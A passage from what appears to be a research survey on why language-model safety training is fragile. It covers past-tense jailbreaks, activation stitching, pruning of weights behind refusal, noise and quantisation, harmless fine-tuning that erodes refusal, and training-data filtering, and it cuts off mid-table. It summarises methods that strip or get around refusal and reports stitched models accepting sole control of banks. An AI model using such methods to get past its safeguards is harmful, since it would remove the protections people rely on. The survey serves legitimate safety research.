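| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The first mixture is the best evidence for the prediction, because the attack became much less effective while the model became only slightly more cautious. With the other mixtures, the model refused so many harmless requests that the improvement may have little to do with the past tense. A comparison with the same number of present-tense refusals would have separated the two effects.

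The past tense also exposes a weakness in the theory. Refusal carries over fairly well from English to German, but not from "how do I" to "how did people", although the second change looks far smaller. Unless researchers can say in advance which inputs safety training covers, they risk calling an input uncovered just because the attack worked. Past-tense attacks could also succeed because the model recognises the possible harm but misjudges it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that OpenAI's o1 models often identified a past-tense request as potentially harmful in their reasoning, then answered it because it was about history.

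Other studies broadly support the prediction, but their results differ on how far the protection spreads. In *TRIDENT* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was safer after training on requests disguised with many jailbreak tactics than after training on the same requests disguised with only one. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) also found that more varied jailbreaks in training improved resistance to unseen ones, though the more varied dataset was also larger. But *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied harmful requests written as unfinished text, found that training on three types of unfinished prompt made the model more vulnerable to most other types.

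The evidence for languages is weaker. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained a separate safety filter on between two and 12 languages and tested it on 20. Going from two to four languages helped considerably, and adding more helped less and less. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), training a probe for harmful requests on ten languages instead of English alone brought no average improvement. Neither experiment changed how an assistant behaves. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues trained the language models themselves and found that alignment training in lower-resource languages brought minimal improvement.

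That result contradicts the simplest version of the coverage theory, in which a few translated refusals would be enough. A model may need to understand a language better before safety examples in that language can help. Commercial developers may have closed most of their gap partly by improving their models' general command of these languages, but they do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to distinguish that effect from the effect of better safety data.

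## Aligned models run on their base model's internal activations

Many jailbreak experiments leave out the base model, so they cannot show whether an attack restores the base model's behaviour or produces something new. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran an aligned model and its base model on the same prompt, replaced the aligned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and let the aligned model's remaining layers finish the answer. In several models, refusals became much rarer even though most of the aligned layers were still running.

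### Stitching two versions of a model

The operation is called activation stitching. It works because a base model and its aligned version have the same number of layers and use vectors of the same length. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation after layer l, stitching at that layer sets

h⁽ˡ⁾(aligned) ← h⁽ˡ⁾(base)

for every token of the prompt and every token of the answer as the model writes it.

Take a model with 32 layers, stitched at layer 10. With B for the base model's layers and A for the aligned model's, the stitched model computes

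A₃₂(… A₁₂(A₁₁(B₁₀(… B₂(B₁(text))))))

The aligned model's first ten layers no longer have any effect, but its other 22 do. Nobody trained those 22 layers to process the base model's activations, so the stitched model might produce gibberish. It might also refuse as usual. Sharma and Trivedi use the term "representational inertia" for a third outcome, in which the stitched model writes fluently and behaves like the base model.

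Stitching at layer 32 would give almost exactly the base model, so refusal must fall to the base model's rate by that point. An earlier fall is more informative, because more aligned layers run after the stitch without restoring refusal.

### The depth at which refusal gives way

Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of base and aligned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, compliance or degenerate (empty, looping, unrelated or garbled text). The refusal rate excludes degenerate answers. In the table, refusal counts as half lost when its rate is midway between the aligned model's and the base model's.

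| Aligned model | Depth at which refusal was half lost | Refusal at the deepest stitches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | Almost zero |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo-2-13B | 35% | About half the original rate |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | The base model's rate, which is high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | About half the original rate |
| Tülu-3-8B | 88% | About half the original rate |

The result for Tülu is weak evidence of inertia, because at 88% depth only four of its 32 layers are still the aligned model's. The results for Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo are more striking. The depths are also approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B, 75% corresponds to layer 21 of 28, but two of the paper's appendices give layers 17 and 24 for the change.

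Llama-2's refusal rate depends heavily on whether broken answers are counted. Without stitching, it refused 97 of the 100 requests and complied with three. Stitched at layer 10, it refused 28, complied with 34 and produced broken text for 38. It therefore refused in 28% of all answers, but in 45% (28 of 62) of the usable ones. Refusals fell by 69, while compliant answers rose by only 31. At greater depths, about half of Llama-2's answers were broken. The result is clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusals fell from 93 to 56 at layer 24 while its compliant answers rose from four to 41, with no increase in broken text.

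Sharma and Trivedi checked whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. When they added random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations, Llama-2 still refused 98% of the requests. Using base activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish. Adding the average difference between the two models, the same vector for every request, left refusal at 94%. The effect therefore depends on the base model's representation of the particular request. Refusal also did not change until base activations made up more than half of the mixture.

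Stitching restored the base model's willingness to help more fully than its way of writing. A second judge compared each stitched answer with the answers of both original models. At layer 15, all of Llama-2's usable answers were closer to the base model's in content, style and stance. For Qwen2.5-7B, only about half were, even at layer 26.

### Flattery, power and erased knowledge

The same thing happened to behaviours other than refusal. In one test question, a user wants a computer system with sole authority over all the banks in America and asks whether the model can do it. The aligned Qwen2.5-7B answered that it had no such capability. When stitched at layer 13 or deeper, it answered that it would be glad to get started. Across the questions about power, most of the models accepted power in 60% to 80% of their answers when stitched at the deepest layers. Qwen2.5-14B was the exception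 and declined about 70% of the time.

Sycophancy, here agreement with whatever opinion the user has stated, returned by 19% to 25% depth in Llama-2, Mistral and Tülu, and by 46% to 60% in the Qwen and OLMo models. Tülu had kept half of its refusals until 88% depth, so different behaviours can change at different depths in the same model. Correct answers fell by almost half on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and also on HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in an everyday scene and has nothing to do with safety.

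Stitching restores the earlier model's behaviour, whether good or bad, so it can also remove harmful behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi took models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice and gave them the activations of the clean models they came from. Stitching at about 40% depth almost eliminated the broad misalignment.

Results on unlearning need more careful interpretation, although they also seem to show knowledge surviving attempts to suppress it. Sharma and Trivedi tested three versions of the model Zephyr 7B from which developers had tried to erase dangerous biological knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, the original model answered 70% correctly and a version made with a method called RMU answered 26%. RMU had changed only layers 6 to 8. Replacing the RMU version's activations at layer 6 with the original model's restored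 the score to the original level, even though layers 7 and 8 were still altered.

To test whether the stitched model's answers came from the original model, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original the same questions with the options in a different order. The stitched model picked the letter that was right for the reordered question 60.6% of the time and the letter that was right for its own question 12.6% of the time, so its answers had come from the original model. A test without the original gives better evidence that some knowledge survived unlearning. Removing a single direction, calculated from the unlearned model's own activations, raised that model's accuracy from 31.0% to 48.9%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

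The same doubt applies to refusal. During stitching, the base model's early layers process the request and the unfinished answer, so the compliance may originate in the base model. The experiment shows that the aligned model's later layers often fail to block a harmful answer. It does not show that the aligned model could have begun to comply by itself, which the claim that the suppressed behaviour survives alignment training requires.

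### Reversal and location

A reversal at layer 10 could mean that alignment training placed refusal in the first ten layers. It could also mean that refusal depends on later layers too, and that these contribute only when they receive a signal from the aligned early layers. To test which is true, Sharma and Trivedi reversed the stitch, feeding the aligned model's early layers into the base model's later ones. If refusal is in the early layers, they should be enough to make the base model refuse.

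The early aligned layers were enough to restore refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu. Llama-2 needed somewhat more, with 14 aligned layers restoring 90% of the aligned model's refusal rate. For sycophancy, the backward stitch never reached the aligned rate in Llama-2 or Tülu, so the early layers were not enough to reproduce the effect of the sycophancy training, even though a stitch at an early layer could undo it.

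*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on a smaller scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the activation at one token position was enough to make the model give an answer it was withholding, but making it refuse again took changes at many positions. When the researchers replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give a wrong answer, a change at one position could turn the behaviour on or off. Refusal may therefore be easier to remove than to restore, unlike obedience to an ordinary instruction.

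An appendix to *Representational Inertia* presents the strongest challenge to inertia as a general law. Sharma and Trivedi trained base models to refuse, using the same data but different methods. One method was LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Llama 3.1 8B models trained with LoRA lost half of their refusals when stitched at layers 12 to 20 of 32. When training could change all the weights, the models didn't lose half of their refusals until layer 30 or 31, if at all, and mostly broken text replaced the lost refusals. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained this second way, kept refusing in all five runs.

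Later layers can evidently learn to refuse even when they receive base activations, so fine-tuned layers do not always revert to base behaviour. Whether they learn this depends on the model and how the developer trains it. The training data in this experiment taught little except when to refuse, so the experiment cannot explain the depths found in the released models.

### From stitching to text

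Stitching makes little sense as an attack, because anyone who can do it already has the base model's weights and could run the base model instead. Because stitching is not an input, its relevance to jailbreaks depends on whether text can push an aligned model into a similar state.

Stitching only the prompt's activations is closer to what an input can do, because the model then writes its answer unaided. This version was much weaker than the full stitch. Llama-2 kept refusing at every depth, although the full stitch had cut its refusals to 3% from layer 15 on. At layer 28, Tülu refused 72% of the requests, compared with 34% under the full stitch. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two versions gave matching results only down to about half depth. Much of the full stitch's effect therefore comes from replacing activations while the model writes its answer. Even the weaker version overstates what an attacker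 can do with text, because real text has to pass through the aligned model's own early layers.

Sharma and Trivedi offer a second link to inputs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to break off its answer and refuse, using 70 harmful requests with the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer stitched at layer 10. According to the paper's introduction, this raised refusal on "held-out jailbreaks" from 54.8% to 95.4%. In the results table, those figures are for plain harmful requests with the stitch still in place, so the test used new requests but the same attack the model had been trained against.

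The table also gives the results for real text jailbreaks, averaged over 26 techniques. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Training | Refusal when stitched | Refusal of text jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 51.0% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary refusals | 60.6% | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Against stitching | 95.4% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
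| Recovery from harmful openings | 96.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Latent adversarial | 98.4% | 88.2% | 36.8% |

Training against stitching helped against text, but ordinary refusal training on the same 70 requests achieved about three quarters of the gain, so most of it came from practice at refusing. The remaining gap of six points is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training's results, which was seven points across three runs. On Llama-2-7B-chat the gap was larger, at 88.0% compared with 76.5% after ordinary training. But training against stitching also left that model more cautious, answering 49.7% of the harmless requests compared with 59.3% after ordinary training.

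A model can also resist most text jailbreaks and still revert almost completely when it runs on its base model's activations. After training against stitching, Llama-2 refused 88.0% of the text jailbreaks, but only 3.1% of plain requests when base activations were stitched in for the whole answer.

If text jailbreaks worked by returning a model to its base state, harmful answers should come with activations closer to the base model's. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this in small models that they had trained to imitate the safety reasoning of stronger ones. The activations for harmful answers were closer to those of each model's starting model, the version before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang then had the models write eight answers to each request and kept the one whose activations were furthest from the starting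 model's. With distance measured at one fixed layer, this cut attack success by 28.2% to 35.4% on three sets of harmful prompts, two of which consisted of jailbreaks.

However, those starting models were already assistants. The prediction mostly failed when Pathmanathan and Huang repeated the test on pretrained models and their ordinary aligned versions. The same selection changed attack success by at most 2.3%. Choosing the best layer for each test after seeing the results gave reductions of 9.2% to 19.9%, but this overstates how well the method works. They conclude that the closeness to the starting model may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

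A rival account is that jailbreaks make a model treat unsafe requests as safe, rather than turning it back into a base model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that safety training separates the activations for safe and unsafe requests into different clusters. Jailbreak prompts produced activations closer to the safe ones, and the paper concludes that the model processes these prompts as if they were safe. On this account, a jailbroken model is still responding as an assistant would to a harmless request, which would also explain why jailbroken answers so often look like an assistant's.

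### Wrappers and toxic neurons

The idea that training leaves old abilities in place predates stitching. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, called the part that training adds a "wrapper". They pretrained small models to count letters in a string, with the letter a by far the most common target. They then fine-tuned the models to count b instead, on strings that always had one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original count.

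The strings were included to make that shortcut available, so the experiment shows that a wrapper can form, but not that safety training builds one. In a more realistic experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple stories, some with a plot twist, and then trained the twists away. In one version, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The training loss, a steadier measure, also fell much faster in the models previously trained to write twists, so some of the ability had survived, though it took retraining to bring it out.

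Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real language model, GPT-2 medium, and the preference optimisation method DPO. Most of a model's neurons have a key vector k and a value vector v. Given an activation x, such a neuron adds

σ(x · k) v

to it, where σ is a function that stays near zero unless x matches the key. Some of GPT-2's value vectors make swear words and insults more likely. DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke it. The toxic neurons themselves hardly changed. Tiny changes throughout the network had moved x away from their keys. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of those keys by ten, the score went back up to 0.458.

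DPO spreads its changes thinly, unlike a wrapper, which sits in a few neurons or late layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model causes this. The stitching experiments also suggest a spread-out change. Replacing any four consecutive layers of the aligned Llama-2 with base layers left the refusal rate at 94% or more, while replacing eight lowered it to 33%.

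*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-authored, corrected part of this account. The study took four pretrained models, including GPT-2 medium, and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to the activity they would have after DPO. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did, so DPO does not work mainly by quietening those neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing only the toxic neurons lowered it to 0.488. The rest of DPO's effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network, although nearly half of all neurons moved slightly in the toxic direction.

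The correction concerns how DPO suppresses toxicity. It does not undermine the finding that amplifying seven neurons brings toxicity back, because a neuron can be strong enough to cause a behaviour even if it isn't the main thing that training changed. Yang and colleagues also suggest that, because the masking is so thin, small disruptions anywhere in the model could reactivate harm. They did not test this, and the noise experiment on Llama-2 is evidence against it, at least for refusal. Random noise as large as the whole difference between base and aligned activations left 98% of refusals in place.

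## Whether safety behaviour is more fragile than other behaviour

Most studies of jailbreaks and retraining measure only safety, so they cannot test the claim that refusal is more fragile than other skills. Only a few measure how the same disturbance affects both refusal and other skills, and most of those disturb the network instead of the input.

### Keeping to a rule after the facts change

The largest comparison based on inputs alone seems to support the claim that safety behaviour is more fragile than other behaviour. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) found that 12 models were on average 17.4 percentage points more "brittle" on safety questions than on common-sense ones, but it uses "brittle" in an unusual sense.

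Each question in the study has two versions, and the second adds a fact that changes the right answer. For example, waiting is normally a cautious response to an unfamiliar program on a file server, but it becomes harmful once the model learns that the program is encrypting the files. A model is brittle if it answers the first version correctly and then gives the same answer to the second. This happened 32.4% of the time on average on 351 safety dilemmas, compared with 15.1% on two sets of common-sense questions. Every model was more brittle on safety, but the gap ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Qwen3 32B to 55.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

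A model that is brittle in this sense changes its safe choice too rarely when given new text, which is the opposite of how a jailbroken model fails. The result is therefore unrelated to restoring base-model behaviour. If anything, new text changed the models' safety choices less readily than their common-sense answers.

The measured gap may also be too large. Choi and Kwon told the language model that wrote the updates to make the new common-sense answers unambiguous, but let it keep the safety scenarios ethically complex. Clearer common-sense updates would be easier to follow, which would widen the gap, though Choi and Kwon argue that this difference in clarity strengthens their finding. In a fairer test with 73 matched pairs of questions and four models, the gap was 11.9 points, and two of the models accounted for most of it. Some of the persistence also came from models treating the updates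 as unreliable. When the prompt described the updates as unverified, the average rate on safety dilemmas in seven models rose from 25.0% to 44.4%.

### Ordinary skills under attack

Odd inputs can also impair skills unrelated to safety. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) added irrelevant quantities to mathematical word problems without changing the correct answers, and models mistakenly used the extra numbers. *MSCR* (2025) replaced a single word in each question, which significantly lowered accuracy for nearly all of the twelve models tested.

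Newer models have the same weakness. *Seirênes* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write hints that mislead a solver. The hints typically begin with a valid step and then introduce a false one. They also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much stronger models that were not used in the training. Each hint is an argument for a wrong answer, so it tests more than resistance to distraction.

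The closest parallel to a jailbreak comes from FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, which used GCG, the same search that finds suffixes to overcome refusal. The researchers trained open Pythia models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, then searched for ten tokens that would flip the answer when added to the end of the text. The attack succeeded almost every time on some of the smaller models. Larger models tended to resist better, but chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes a tenfold increase.

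Training on attacked examples helped much more, especially in larger models. After ten rounds of this training on film reviews, a stronger version of the attack still succeeded about half the time on the smaller models, but less than 20% of the time on the larger ones.

These studies show that inputs can also break behaviour unrelated to safety, but they can't show that safety behaviour is equally fragile, because their results have no common scale. Flipping one label is easier than turning a refusal into a page of accurate instructions. The Pythia models had also learned to recognise spam in a short final stage of training, just as chat models learn to refuse. Their failures could therefore mean either that everything a network learns is fragile or that only what it learned last is fragile.

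### Removing the weights behind refusal

Other researchers have looked for a part of the network that supports safety behaviour and little else. If that part is small, slight damage to it might destroy the behaviour.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a part in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They scored the importance of each weight W for a set of answers as the average of

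|W · ∂L/∂W|

where L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts those answers. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored every weight twice, on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary helpful answers. They then deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. (They call these "neurons", although a neuron normally has thousands of weights.)

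Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, because three have two options and three have four. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove roughly 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

The second method did less damage. It breaks each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and removes those that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, could raise compliance with plain harmful requests to 71% and leave accuracy at 58%. The compliance figure comes from counting refusal phrases, which can overstate how often the model complied.

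Wei and colleagues had to separate the weights that matter for safety from those that matter for ability. When they deleted the weights most important for refusals, regardless of what else those weights did, accuracy dropped to about 35%, no better than guessing. The weights most important for safety are evidently also important for almost everything else the model does.

The experiment does not compare refusal with another narrow skill. Deleting a well-chosen 3% of the weights might also remove a model's French or its arithmetic and leave its other abilities intact. Without that comparison, the small proportion shows that refusal is separable from general ability, but not that it is more fragile than other specific abilities.

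Freezing weights did not preserve the model's safety behaviour during retraining. After Wei and colleagues retrained the model on 50 harmless examples, it failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. The figure was still 91% when they froze almost half of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety. Retraining can apparently get around the original refusal mechanism without changing it.

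### Evidence against a separate safety part

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that seems to contradict the pruning results. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each one, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the main directions of the difference. Some defences protect these directions during later training, on the assumption that they hold the model's safety behaviour.

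To test the assumption, the researchers retrained the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the resulting change that lay along the main alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should contain much of the change from training on harmful answers and little of the change from training on mathematics.

The main alignment directions contained similar shares of the effects of mathematical and harmful retraining. In the smallest Qwen model, full retraining on mathematics raised accuracy from 47% to 61%, and keeping only the top quarter of the directions preserved 43% of that gain. With harmful retraining, the same quarter preserved 46% of the increase in harmfulness. A random quarter preserved about a fifth of each effect. Any change along the main alignment directions has a large effect, whether or not it is harmful.

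Removing these directions also failed to block harmful learning without blocking useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues retrained models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples and deleted the part of the weight change that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. They also compared the main directions of different training runs. Alignment and harmful retraining were never the pair that overlapped most, as they should have been if safety had its own part of the network that both changed in opposite ways. In the ordinary aligned models, the strongest overlap was between mathematics and harmful retraining.

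The two studies are compatible because they examined different things. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest changes that alignment training made, while the pruning experiments targeted whatever affects refusal but isn't needed for general ability. A small part of the model can fit that description even if most of what supports safety also supports other skills. Ponkshe and colleagues similarly argue that a refusal direction can control refusal in one finished model without being a stable, separate store of safety.

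### Noise and compression

Noise is a fairer test of fragility because it does not target safety. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to Llama 3 8B Instruct or quantised it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. They then measured its general accuracy on 11 tests and its harmful answers to HarmBench requests.

The original model scored 67.8% on the general tests. It gave harmful answers to 10.7% of the requests according to HarmBench's own judge, and to 8.3% according to a second judge, Llama Guard 3. The table shows the model's losses as shares of its original accuracy and of the answers originally judged safe.

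| Disturbance | Accuracy lost | Safe answers lost (HarmBench) | Safe answers lost (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | 4% | 12% | 11% |
| Weights and activations in 4 bits | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| Strongest weight noise | 12% | 7% | 15% |
| Strongest activation noise | 24% | 14% | 59% |

The results for mild quantisation support the claim that safety behaviour is more fragile, since safety fell about three times as much as accuracy. The other results depend on the judge used to score safety. Under strong noise, general accuracy fell more than safety according to HarmBench's judge, but less according to Llama Guard. If the general tests are multiple-choice, their scores also understate the loss of accuracy, because a model can guess some answers correctly.

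Safety alignment is fragile under simple perturbations, as the original paper says, but the paper's table shows that the rest of the model is fragile too. How much safety degrades also depends on training. With everything stored in 4 bits, 100 steps of extra safety training lowered the share of harmful answers from 25.7% to 14.7%. A further stage, which tests the model under small random changes to its weights and adjusts it accordingly, lowered the share to 12.3%.

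### Harmless retraining

The strongest evidence that safety behaviour is more fragile than other behaviour comes from retraining on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, researchers retrained two assistants on examples from Alpaca and measured both compliance with harmful requests and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. They used both LoRA, the lighter method, and retraining that could change all the weights.

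| Retraining | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

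Qwen's result with 100 examples is the clearest case of safety behaviour being more fragile, because most of its refusals disappeared while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. LoRA with 5,000 examples had a similarly selective effect on Llama but hardly affected Qwen. Training all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples left it little better than guessing on MMLU, so its loss of safety by that point was part of a general loss of ability.

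MMLU tests knowledge from pretraining, so it cannot replace a test of a harmless skill learned as late as refusal. The researchers tried to add such a skill by training copies of both models on science questions or on questions about news articles, then retraining them on the same 100 Alpaca examples.

In most cases, the first training taught too little to make a useful control. Llama's science score, for instance, fell from 92.6% to 90.9%, so it had no measurable gain to lose. The exception was Qwen on news questions. Its score, which measures how closely answers match the reference wording, rose from 32.1 to 39.4 and then fell only to 37.9, keeping about four fifths of the gain. By contrast, a version of Qwen with extra safety training went from complying with no harmful requests to complying with 72.4% of them. This comparison supports the view that refusal is fragile for some reason other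 than being recently learned, but it rests on one skill in one model.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* explains the difference by measuring how sharply the model's predictions respond to changes in its weights. The most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. A change along a few directions could therefore do more damage to refusal. But refusals resemble each other much more than answers to science questions do, which might concentrate the sensitivity even if refusal had no special mechanism.

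The lost refusals were easy to restore. After the models were retrained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples reduced their compliance with harmful requests to zero, so the models had probably kept most of what they needed to refuse.

### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that refusal could also be fragile simply because developers teach it with little data. They treat a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity achieves the best overall compression of its training data by favouring the largest dataset. When new training disturbs the model, it therefore loses what it learned from the smaller datasets first.

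Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on every spring, so the softest one stretches most. In their analogy, the size of a dataset is its stiffness:

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ∝ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here |D₁| is the amount of pretraining data, |D₂| is the amount of alignment data, and each ΔKL is how much further the new training moves the model's predictions from that dataset. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the predictions move roughly 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

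The theorem behind the analogy determines this ratio only up to a constant factor. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data and a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The theorem isn't specific to safety, so any behaviour that a model learned from a small dataset should be just as fragile.

The experiments all used retraining, so they are not direct evidence about inputs. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.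 In both Llama 2 models, the difference in loss was smaller for safety data than for ordinary Alpaca instructions, though one would expect it to be larger if safety were especially fragile.

In the other set, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The good behaviour declined quickly at first and then levelled off. The early decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The pattern was the same whether the good behaviour was a safe answer or a positive film review, so it is not specific to safety.

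Models trained on more good examples lost their good behaviour faster, although the spring analogy predicts that a larger dataset makes behaviour harder to change. Ji and colleagues attribute this to those models having moved further from pretraining, and so having further to return. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, more safety data did give some protection. After 100 harmless examples, harmful compliance was 85.7% in a Llama trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% in one trained on 10,000. This is the direction the analogy predicts, but the benefit is small for about 40 times as much data.

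Even if the elasticity argument is right about retraining, it does not explain jailbreaks. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot make the model fit one dataset worse in order to fit another better.

### What jailbreaks reveal about values

The fragility of refusal matters to a wider dispute about whether alignment training gives models values at all. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that it does not. The essay disputes the hope that capable models will pick up human values easily because their training text is full of them. It argues that, if they did, a rule against helping people cause serious harm should be among the easiest to learn, because the rule is simple, developers reward it consistently, and companies have strong reasons to make it work. Yet people get around it by changing the tense or language of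 a request. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule that fail outside the training examples, which is a stronger interpretation of mismatched generalisation.

The best evidence for this view is that models can recognise harm and still go along with it. In Kwon's prefill experiments, the harm signal was strong on requests that the model then answered. In the context-flip study, Choi and Kwon asked three models to predict what would happen if they kept to their original choice after the update. The models correctly predicted the harm in 84.7% of the cases where they had been brittle. In 76% of a sample of written explanations from 11 models, the model rejected a whole type of action whatever the situation. This looks more like following a rule about actions than concern for their results, although a person with strict moral principles might reason the same way.

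Jailbreaks may instead be ordinary adversarial examples. Changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice can make an image classifier mislabel it, and it would be odd to blame this failure of perception on the classifier's values. The best support for this view is FAR.AI's finding that the search method that produces suffixes that defeat refusal also produces suffixes that make models misjudge spam and film reviews. The mathematics results also support it, since nobody concludes that a model never learned arithmetic when a misleading hint leads it to a wrong answer.

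The essay rejects this reading in a footnote because jailbroken models seem to represent the rule they are breaking. But a network can hold information that its output does not use, and this may also happen in harmless tasks. Researchers could check by training a probe on a spam classifier and testing whether the probe still detects spam after a suffix flips the classifier's answer. If it does, a gap between what a model represents and what it does would be a general weakness of neural networks and would be little evidence about values.

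Some jailbreaks fit neither reading well. A commenter on the essay points to requests supported by a false story, such as one from a user who claims to miss hearing a late grandmother recite a napalm recipe as a lullaby. If the story were true, answering might do no further harm, so the assistant may have sound values but poor judgement about whom to believe. Another commenter compares this to the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys a planet thinking it is a simulation. This explanation fails when the model shows signs of recognising the harm, as it did under prefill. The first commenter also argues that in role-play the assistant keeps its values but another character answers. The essay's author replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters.

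Refusal carries over to new requests and, to a large extent, from English to German. A list of memorised cases would not explain this, so the claim that training instilled no values goes beyond the evidence. A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when it is reworded in the past tense, which is good evidence that the learned rule is narrower than developers intended. Gibberish suffixes that get past refusal are weaker evidence of this, because they also work on tasks that don't involve values.

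## Models that never learned the unwanted behaviour

Every experiment so far has attacked a model that learned the unwanted behaviour in pretraining, so the natural control is a model that never learned it. Jailbreaks should fail on such a model if they work by restoring behaviour learned in pretraining. If they still succeed, either the prompt supplied the behaviour or the model inferred it from something else.

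A developer can make this kind of model by deleting the relevant documents before pretraining. Few researchers have tried, because it means training a language model from scratch.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered one field of hazardous scientific knowledge out of the training data. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. About 8% of the documents were flagged. The strong filter deleted all of them. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which could approve them. This roughly halved the deletions in that phase. Even the most thorough use of the classifier added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

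They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to reach that total. None had alignment training, so a low score can't be a refusal that looks like ignorance.

The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side. Guessing would score 25% on both tests and on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

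| Model | Hazardous questions, options shown | Hazardous questions, answers scored separately | MMLU |
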